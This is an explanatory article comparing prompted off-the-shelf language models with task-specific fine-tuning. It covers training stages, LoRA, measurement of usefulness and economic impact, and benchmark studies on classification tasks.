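# How useful large language models are without task-specific fine-tuning: what was expected and what was found

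## What using a model without fine-tuning means, and how usefulness is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a piece of writing, it calculates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on examples. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. A user normally takes the model as the developer supplies it, types a request and reads the reply. Someone with many labelled examples can instead train the model further on one job, which is called task-specific fine-tuning.

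Until around 2020, people usually got good results on a language task by fine-tuning a model for it. This is a nuisance because someone has to collect and label thousands of examples for each new task. Off-the-shelf models are of interest because they avoid this work. They are general-purpose language models that people use as the developer supplies them, with no further training on their own task. How useful such a model is depends a good deal on whether we measure its test scores or its effect on a country's wealth, and different kinds of study provide the evidence for each.

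### How a developer makes a model

Pretraining begins with random weights and an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Most of the text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85% of Dolma, an openly published training collection of three trillion tokens, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Nobody tells the model what the text is for, but web pages contain translations, quizzes with their answers and reviews with star ratings. A model that predicts such pages well has learned some of what it takes to translate, answer questions or rate reviews.

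Pretraining yields a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model continues text. It may well follow a customer's question with more customers' questions instead of an answer, because that is what tends to come next on a web forum.

So developers train the model a second time, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out an influential recipe for this, developed at OpenAI and starting from the company's 2020 base model, GPT-3. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a separate reward model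 to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team used another 31,000 prompts to adjust the language model's weights so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. They called the result InstructGPT.

The small amount of data had a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT added made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

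Developers have since added reasoning tuning, which trains a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, often on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Even so, the stages after pretraining use comparatively little data. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a fully open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of a more specialised middle stage, and 45 billion, under 1% of the total, of post-training, the collective name for the instruction, preference and reasoning stages. Post-training takes a larger share of the time. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives about 47 days for pretraining and the middle stage of the larger version and about nine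 for post-training, partly because they had to run each post-training stage several times to find settings that worked.

An off-the-shelf chat model has therefore already had plenty of fine-tuning. "Without fine-tuning" is loose shorthand for "without fine-tuning on the user's task", and even that distinction can be unclear. SmolTalk2, a post-training dataset for another open model, includes synthetic questions that its makers derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics. A model trained on SmolTalk2 has not seen any particular user's data, but it has already been fine-tuned on school arithmetic.

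### One job, done each way

Suppose a retailer wants to sort customer complaints into ten categories: late delivery, damaged goods, wrong item, billing, refunds, product safety, account access, staff conduct, website faults, and other.

With zero-shot prompting, an employee writes an instruction that lists the ten categories, perhaps with a line explaining each, pastes in a complaint and asks for one category name. With few-shot prompting, the employee also pastes in some complaints that a person has already sorted, say two per category. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined the two settings this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and stressed that neither changes the model's weights. The examples influence the answer only because they are in the text the model is continuing, so the software has to send them again with every new complaint. In 2020 a prompt had room for 10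 to 100 examples, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Stoltz and colleagues give a range of 60,000 to a million tokens for models from 2024, which leaves room for many more examples.

For task-specific fine-tuning, the retailer's staff label a larger set, perhaps 5,000 complaints. (Brown and colleagues put the typical number at thousands to hundreds of thousands.) The training program then adjusts the weights, written $\Phi$, to make the staff's labels as probable as possible:

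$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a complaint, $y$ is its correct label, and $y_t$ is the label's $t$-th token. This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, applied to a narrow set of complaint-label pairs. The retailer then has its own copy of the model, and each copy of a model the size of GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that bulk. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

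$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. In GPT-3 an attention matrix (one of those that relate each token to the others) measures 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so training sets out from exactly the model that the developer supplied. Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and they could add $BA$ into $W_0$ afterwards so that the adapted model ran no slower.

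*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided the added weights covered all of the model's layers and not only the attention matrices. LoRA did worse when the data exceeded the capacity of the added weights. Five thousand complaints should be well within that capacity. LoRA still counts as task-specific fine-tuning, since somebody has to label the complaints and run the training.

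The retailer can also leave the weights alone and build software around the model, which is called scaffolding. A program might add the customer's order record to the prompt, run the model three times and take the majority answer, reject anything that is not one of the ten category names, and pass split votes to a person. Document search is a common component that can supply information from after the model's training data end. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024. If the software runs the model in a loop, so that it looks up an order through a tool, receives the result and then selects whether to issue a refund or write to the courier, the system is an agent.

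Systems can combine these methods, which makes comparisons difficult. A program that finds the twenty most similar past complaints and pastes them into the prompt uses scaffolding to do few-shot prompting, and it needs labelled complaints as much as fine-tuning does. Even zero-shot prompting requires some labelled examples for testing. Stoltz and colleagues advise researchers to check any model against a hand-labelled sample of their own material, whatever its published scores, and the retailer would be wise to do the same with a few hundred complaints before trusting any of these systems.

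### Where the expectation began

The idea that a prompt might replace fine-tuning comes mostly from Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper. They disliked needing a new dataset for every task, and suspected that models fine-tuned on narrow data were relying on quirks in those data, so that their scores exaggerated their ability. They pointed out that people can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples. Earlier attempts to get models to do this had gone badly. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering. The team hypothesized that larger models would be better at this. They trained a model with 175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing any weights. The results varied widely.

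| Test | What it asks | GPT-3, few-shot (% correct) | Best fine-tuned system at the time (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| PIQA | Common-sense questions about the physical world | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| RACE-h | Multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |

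The TriviaQA result is the more impressive of the two successes, because the fine-tuned system could search 21 million documents and GPT-3 had only its weights. The PIQA score is less reliable, because the team's own checks suggested that some of the test material might have been in the training text. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but none helped, and they found that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text.

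All four rows compare GPT-3 with other groups' systems. A year later, Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing GPT-3 with and without fine-tuning. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 got 40.6% right with six examples in the prompt and 89.5% after fine-tuning. Guessing gets about 33%. They titled the appendix "Large language models still need parameter updates", which was a fair reading for the GPT-3 of 2021.

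These scores are dated because GPT-3 was a base model with no instruction training. Evidence from Ouyang and colleagues suggests that such training helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. Later comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned models are a better guide to current models.

### What counts as useful

A test score is the cheapest thing to measure. For the complaints, a researcher takes 1,000 that people have already sorted and counts the matches. Accuracy is the share that the system gets right. It can hide a bad failure in a rare category: if only 50 of the 1,000 complaints concern product safety, a system that never uses that category can still reach 95%. F1 guards against this by combining two shares, the proportion of the system's "safety" labels that are correct (precision) and the proportion of true safety complaints that it finds (recall):

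$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 50 complaints are about safety, and the system labels 40 complaints "safety" and is right about 30 of them, precision is 75% (30 of 40), recall is 60% (30 of 50) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67%. With ten categories, researchers often average the ten F1 scores.

Any such figure comes from a sample, so careful studies report a confidence interval with it. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 complaints has an interval of roughly 88% to 92%. With only 100 complaints, the interval widens to roughly 84% to 96%, which is wide enough to contain many claimed improvements.

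Unlike classification, much of what people want from a model has no right answer. Ouyang and colleagues categorised the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending and found that 46% asked for open-ended writing and 3.5% for classification, the kind of task that academic tests score most easily.

The next level up is the time a piece of work takes and its quality. For example, a study might test whether a clerk with the model sorts complaints faster than a clerk without it, and as well. The change in speed or quality on a single piece of work is the task-level gain. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, which assigns the tool by chance so that having it is the only systematic difference between the groups. When the participants are doing their real jobs, the trial is a field experiment.

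Customers want their complaints resolved, not just sorted, so resolved complaints are the finished output. If the refunds desk already has a backlog, faster sorting makes its queue longer. If sorting takes a tenth of a clerk's week and the model halves that time, it frees 5% of the week, which may lead to more resolved complaints or to nothing measurable. Pass-through is the share of a task-level gain that reaches finished output, pay, profit or national productivity.

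Company results, such as costs, revenue and profit, are harder to attribute to a tool, because firms rarely assign software at random. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got the tool with the change in a group that did not. Suppose a branch with the model goes from 40 resolved complaints per clerk per day to 50, while a branch without it goes from 40 to 46 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 10 minus 6, or 4 complaints per clerk per day. The method assumes that both branches would have changed by the same amount without the tool, but a branch that volunteers for new software may have been improving anyway.

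National productivity is usually measured as output per hour worked across the whole economy. A change in how one retailer sorts complaints is too small to detect in that figure, and researchers can't withhold AI from a randomly chosen half of a country's firms. Estimates of AI's effect on national productivity therefore depend on assumptions about how many tasks it affects, how much time it saves on each, and what people do with that time.

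## Four views of how useful off-the-shelf models are

Hardly anyone now argues that off-the-shelf models are useless. People disagree about what to credit when a model helps, and about how much of the gain on a task shows up in financial results. Some hold that a general model can already do most language tasks from a prompt, and that observers keep underestimating it. Researchers who compare methods tend to reply that dependable results come from fine-tuning or scaffolding. Other critics accept the gains on single tasks but think these tasks are too small a part of jobs and organisations to justify the headlines. Some economists expect large gains, but only after firms have reorganised.

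### A prompt is enough for most language tasks

This case starts with the labour that a prompt saves. If the retailer from earlier also wants to detect angry customers, an employee writes a second prompt instead of labelling thousands more complaints. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor criticise the hype around AI, but their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes this change well. They picture computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. With machine learning, programmers could supply training examples instead of writing rules for each task. With language models, they often don't need the examples either. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it is now relatively trivial to build a translation application.

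People who could never have trained a model may gain the most from off-the-shelf ones. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Text Classifiers*, Wang, Pang and Lin (2023) found prompted models effective on three of the four datasets they tried, and recommended them especially to small businesses and teams that know little about text classification. Such a team would have no classifier without prompting, so comparing a prompted model with a well-trained classifier doesn't reflect its actual options.

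People who hold this view also expect each release to handle a wider range of tasks. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI bet on this with GPT-3. The writer Benjamin Todd names four sources of progress since then: pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation when answering, and agent scaffolding. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four were still working in October 2026. If that continues, prompting may succeed next year on a task where it fails this year, without any effort by the user.

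The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues in *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) that observers keep underestimating AI progress because of "exponential blindness". It cites work by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. On FAI's reading, that length doubles every five to seven months. Todd describes a similar mistake with test scores. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect 6% next, but if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the next score will be 8%. After scoring 18 months of forecasts, Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

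FAI also reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers argued in a preprint that METR's curve was about to flatten. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were on the old trend. This was evidence against the prediction, though two releases can't show that the curve will never flatten.

Many leaders of AI companies go further and predict that a century's worth of progress will fit into the next few years, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). One can believe that prompting a model is now enough for most language tasks without accepting this prediction.

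### Dependable results come from adaptation

Bucher and Martini (2024) take the opposing view in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. They had models classify news, tweets and speeches by sentiment, emotion, approval or party position, and small fine-tuned models beat prompted versions of ChatGPT and Claude Opus every time. They also released a fine-tuning toolkit for people with little technical skill, which partly answers the complaint that training is only for experts. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) covers 16 datasets and similarly concludes that users need training data "even in the age of LLMs".

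Developers have long since replaced the models in both comparisons, but one reason for the result applies to newer models too. Suppose a lamp arrives late and broken. The retailer's staff file the complaint under damaged goods, because damage is what triggers a refund. A model can't have learned the retailer's rule from the web. Somebody has to put it in the prompt or label enough examples to convey it, and the staff may not realise they have the rule until a newcomer breaks it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the general point that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten. They expect each sector, and sometimes each organisation, to need its own cycle of trial and correction.

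Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument for scaffolding. AI researchers often cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for research methods but reject it for products. Their example is the software that recommends posts on social media, which uses increasingly general models but still needs business rules, an interface and other components that can total a million lines of code. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), mentions that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on pesticide recommendations. OpenAI would have less reason to do this if the model alone were enough.

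The difficulty for this view is that off-the-shelf models now include instruction training, which used to count as adaptation. In the 16-dataset comparison, Flan-T5, a smaller instruction-trained model, beat the larger LLaMA models with every prompt tested. So some of the evidence that adaptation matters is also evidence that off-the-shelf models are useful.

### Tasks are a small part of jobs and organisations

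*AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of the view that AI's effects will be slow. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can control and that it will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that it is minor, and they class it with electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that use it, the early adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. For each stage, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example, a suitable measure and a factor that slows it.

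| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Uplift studies, which test whether a tool helps people work | Being capable is not the same as being reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
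| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Benchmarks show how well a model does tasks that are easy to score, and people go wrong when they read them as evidence about tasks that are hard to score. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that doesn't show how well it can do a lawyer's work. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has right answers, while preparing a court filing is hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Automating court filings would also change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the work that is easiest to test is generally the least like professional practice.

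The gap between what models can do and what they can do reliably slows products down. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades. A mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand each round cautiously. An agent that books travel or answers customers is less dangerous, but its mistakes are still serious enough that companies can't simply let it learn on the job.

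According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The follow-up guide describes this as "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give millions of people access to a model overnight without changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that weren't holding it up, since earlier software had already made most of the easy improvements. Regulation or other outside constraints often keep the real bottlenecks in place. In law, for example, faster drafting may only lead both sides to file more.

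This view doesn't require models to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor some future breakthrough should move anyone towards or away from their position. That makes it hard to test, because no model release can count against it, though a rapid change in jobs or output would. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made an exception for a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

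Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when automation is profitable. A machine has to be significantly cheaper or better than the worker, because the cost of fitting it into the business can cancel out a small advantage. Acemoglu expects firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. Acemoglu's essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation, gives an example from speech recognition. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from the technology for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, a poor match with the market and compatibility problems. Acemoglu prefers AI that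 helps people do new things, such as a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle so that their teacher can step in.

The two camps of critics disagree about how to model AI's effect on work and how large that effect will eventually be. Acemoglu's estimates treat the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI can take over. Narayanan doubts that model. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan can't find an identified ability at which radiologists beat AI that would explain the growth, so a job may be more than its tasks. Narayanan compares AI's eventual effect to the industrial revolution, while Acemoglu thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of AI and may squander much of its potential.

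### The gains are real but late

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and several co-authors are the best-known proponents of the view that a major technology takes time to show up in productivity statistics because firms must first retrain people and redesign their processes. Electricity is the classic example. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, Narayanan and Kapoor write that factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

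Microsoft gives business customers a commercial version of this view, telling them that AI requires redesigned work and that no firm can pause its business while it rebuilds. Microsoft sells the software, so it has an interest in customers blaming their own processes for poor results. Lambert, who writes about AI research, has less commercial interest in this point. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a revolution that is under five years old and could take a century, and calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life".

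The weakness of this view is that a delayed gain looks the same as no gain for years. A retailer still rebuilding its complaints department has the same poor accounts as one whose model will never pay for itself. The view can be tested once some firms have finished reorganising and others haven't. If it is right, those that have finished should be doing better.

### Which views fit together

Most of these views are compatible, because the people who hold them are often measuring different things. Someone can be surprised by each new model and still have expected the productivity figures. Todd thinks that observers underestimated AI, but also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now and sees none. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities". Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly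 while organisations remain the bottleneck.

The case for adaptation is also consistent with slow economic effects, because fine-tuning, scaffolding and retraining all take time and money. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson can agree on the figures so far and still disagree about what they will be in ten years.

The views really contradict each other when someone argues that sufficiently capable models will remove the bottlenecks on their own. Kapoor and colleagues call this argument technological determinism. The history of electric factories would be a poor guide if a future model could redesign the retailer's complaints process and win over its staff. But better models won't remove the obstacles if those are regulation, trust and the time people take to change.

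### Where they part

The remaining disagreements come down to seven questions, most of which researchers can measure.

- Does prompting match training? Bucher and Martini found that it didn't in any of their cases, while Wang and colleagues found it effective in most of theirs. Both used models from 2023 or early 2024, so the useful comparison is with current models, and it should count the cost of the labels.
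- How much does scaffolding contribute? Todd counts it as part of AI progress, while someone comparing methods would subtract it before crediting the model. In predicting world events, general models trail specialised systems by only about six months, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. For some users six months is a valuable lead, and others can just wait.
- Do test scores predict finished jobs? Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them.
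- Do people obtain what a model can do? Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching automatically.
- Does AI save time at work? Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it helps professionals in many occupations, but describe the benefit as typically modest. Enthusiasts expect much more from agents that complete whole assignments.
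- Do the savings reach output? Acemoglu and another pair of economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, put different inputs into the same formula and got productivity gains that differ about tenfold, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026) sets out.
- Were forecasts too high? Todd found that most forecasts of capability were too low, and Acemoglu thinks that popular forecasts of growth are too high, so both may be right. Narayanan and Kapoor made a riskier prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That lead is well within the range of chance, and in the second quarter of 2025 it was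 about 20 points.

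## Does a prompted general model match one trained for the task?

In 2024 the evidence favoured training, as Bucher and Martini's results suggested. Small fine-tuned models did best in every test they ran. Most small classifiers of this sort descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. A BERT-type model converts a passage into numbers, and a final layer turns these into a probability for each label. It doesn't write text. Most have under 400 million weights and can run on a laptop, but they can't classify anything until someone has trained them on labelled examples.

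Researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer general models, and the fine-tuned model no longer always does better. The result seems to depend a good deal on whether the labels mean what someone unfamiliar with the task would guess.

### Four standard tests

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three BERT-type models with two prompted models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The table shows the best F1 score for each group, averaged over the labels. Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on all four tests.

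| Test | What the model decides | Training examples | Best fine-tuned model (F1, %) | Best prompted model (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Whether a short phrase from a review is positive | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News | Which of four topics a news story belongs to | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia | Which of 14 kinds of thing a text describes | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

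Prompted general models scored higher than task-trained models on film reviews, tied with them on short phrases and scored lower on the other two tests. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's score from 91.8 to 94.4 on SST-2 but lowered it from 91.4 to 90.6 on AG News. All four tests have been on the web for years, so some of their texts and labels may have been in the general models' pretraining data, which would inflate the prompted scores.

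The two methods differ far more in running cost than in accuracy. At January 2026 prices, classifying a million film reviews cost $33 with RoBERTa, the most accurate fine-tuned model on that test, and $2,120 with Claude and worked examples. These figures exclude the cost of the labelling and training that RoBERTa needs first. The difference matters little for a small job, since 10,000 reviews would cost 33 cents with RoBERTa and $21 with Claude.

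Fine-tuned models were usually faster too. On three of the tests they typically answered in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, while the prompted models took 0.3 to 1.4. But GPT-4o was faster on the longer film reviews, typically taking 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.48 for BERT and 0.62 for RoBERTa. Valdes Gonzalez ran the BERT-type models on two rented processor cores, so they might well be faster than GPT-4o on a better server.

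### Attack types and emotions

The clearest recent win for fine-tuning comes from political science. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared fine-tuned and general models on the Global Terrorism Database, in which University of Maryland researchers sort attacks into nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. Meher fine-tuned a BERT-type model, Confli-mBERT, on 170,623 attacks from before 2017, and also tested two existing fine-tuned models. The general models got a prompt listing the nine types, with no worked examples. All the models classified the same 2,000 later attacks. An attack can belong to several types, and Meher counted an answer as accurate only if all nine yes-or-no decisions were right.

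| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | F1, averaged over the nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Fine-tuned | 79.7 | 0.71 |
| Confli-mBERT | Fine-tuned | 75.8 | 0.58 |
| ConflLlama | Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 65.9 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted | 61.0 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompted | 56.5 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) | Prompted | 51.9 | 0.37 |

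The best prompted model is seven points less accurate than the weakest fine-tuned one, but Gemini's average F1 (last column) is slightly above Confli-mBERT's. Most of the difference between the prompted and fine-tuned models comes from one category, "Unknown". The three commercial models scored between 0.03 and 0.09 on it, while the two BERT-type models scored 0.61 and 0.65. Without that category, Gemini would average about 0.67, compared with 0.58 for Confli-mBERT and 0.72 for ConfliBERT. These averages are rough, since a sample of 2,000 attacks includes only about eight hijackings.

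The database's coders used the label "Unknown" when they couldn't tell what kind of attack had occurred, and only their past decisions show how much doubt they needed before using it. Descriptions of bombings nearly always include words like "explosion", and on bombings Gemini and Confli-mBERT both had an F1 of 0.95.

Trained models also seem to do better at detecting emotions, though the evidence is thinner. *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?* (Meinert and Koufakou, 2026) compared a Llama model with published results for fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of emotion datasets. Llama consistently did worse when given only an instruction. Adding worked examples helped it substantially on several datasets, but not all. Biswas, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models such as AraBERT, an Arabic relative of BERT, beat prompted GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek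 at detecting emotions in 10,000 Arabic tweets.

More recent general models still have difficulty with fine distinctions between emotions. In *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 1,000 sentences into 13 emotions, and all three got between 38% and 40% right. They did well on sarcasm and desire but consistently failed on love, confusion and shame. The test included no fine-tuned model, so it's hard to know whether the general models are weak at this task or whether people would dispute the labels too.

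### Where prompting did as well or better

In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared nine prompted models with existing fine-tuned ones on 14 sets of texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. The prompts briefly described each label in English. The team ranked the systems from 1 (best) to 10 on each set. GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3, GPT-4o 2.4 and the fine-tuned models 3.2. On the South Slavic sets alone, the gap was smaller, with GPT-4o at 2.5 and the fine-tuned models at 2.8.

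The result varied by task. Most prompted models matched or beat a model trained on 13,000 examples at classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches (three labels). Fine-tuned models beat most prompted models at classifying the genre of web pages (eight labels) and the topic of news and speeches (17 and 22 labels). Kuzman Pungeršek and her colleagues attribute this difference to the genre and topic labels following specific guidelines, whereas sentiment is broad enough for a general model to understand from a short description.

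Two features of the test data complicate this explanation. Only the sentiment sets were freely available to download, so the general models may have been trained on them. The South Slavic genre sets contained only 80 texts each, and the annotators had removed the hard cases, which probably helped the fine-tuned model.

Prompted models performed well in the smaller languages. On parliamentary texts, their scores were 2 to 7 points lower than in English for sentiment and 3 to 10 points lower for topic. Their speed was a bigger problem. The fine-tuned topic model took 0.02 seconds per speech, while most general models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. Processing a million speeches one after another would take the fine-tuned model under six hours and GPT-5 about 64 days.

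*On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models of 7 to 9 billion weights on detecting offensive Danish posts, using eleven kinds of prompt with each. On a test with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive posts, the best combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the best fine-tuned BERT-type model. Fine-tuning the general models with LoRA raised their best score to 0.84.

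The first part of this result is weaker than it looks. The BERT-type model got its 0.66 by calling every post offensive. On an evenly split test, that trick finds all the offensive posts and is right half the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The prompted model's score of 0.68 was barely better than it could have got without judging the posts. The test had only 85 posts, and the team picked the best of 44 combinations of model and prompt after seeing the results. The best prompted score on a larger, balanced test of 255 posts, 0.74, is more convincing.

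A test with the natural mix of posts, about 13% of them offensive, is more informative because a model that called every post offensive would score only about 0.23. On this test, the best prompted model scored 0.45, the best BERT-type model 0.39 and the best fine-tuned general model 0.62. Adl Zarabi and colleagues trained the BERT-type models only lightly, and they leave open whether better training would close the gap. The benefit of fine-tuning the general models is clearer, since it appeared on both the balanced and the natural tests.

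General models can also do well when a program needs a choice from a list and no prose. Jev, a commercial "decision model", returns a probability for each option, and developers have built more than 60 imitations. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, got the same kind of output from an ordinary model without changing its weights. They numbered the options, ended the prompt just before the number would come, and calculated how probable the model found each number. If option $k$ takes the tokens $c_{k,1}, \ldots, c_{k,n_k}$ to write, and $x$ is the prompt, its score and probability are

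$$s_k = \sum_{t=1}^{n_k} \log p(c_{k,t} \mid x, c_{k,<t}), \qquad P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, correctly answered 81.4% of the 231 public questions on the JevBench test. Fine-tuning it on a mixture of decision tasks made little difference. Full fine-tuning lowered the score to 80.1%, while LoRA raised it to 84.0%, a gain of six questions. The original model improved more when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens before choosing an answer. It then got 31 more questions right and scored 94.8%, about the same as prompted GPT-5.6 Sol.

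### What the examples teach

In the Danish study, the basic prompt and the labels used different criteria. The annotators had marked any post with profanity as offensive, but the prompt asked in Danish whether the text was hateful speech. Profanity isn't always hateful, so a model that answers the question correctly will disagree with some of the labels. Fine-tuning corrects this because it trains the model to match the annotators' labels, even where they differ from the literal answer to the question.

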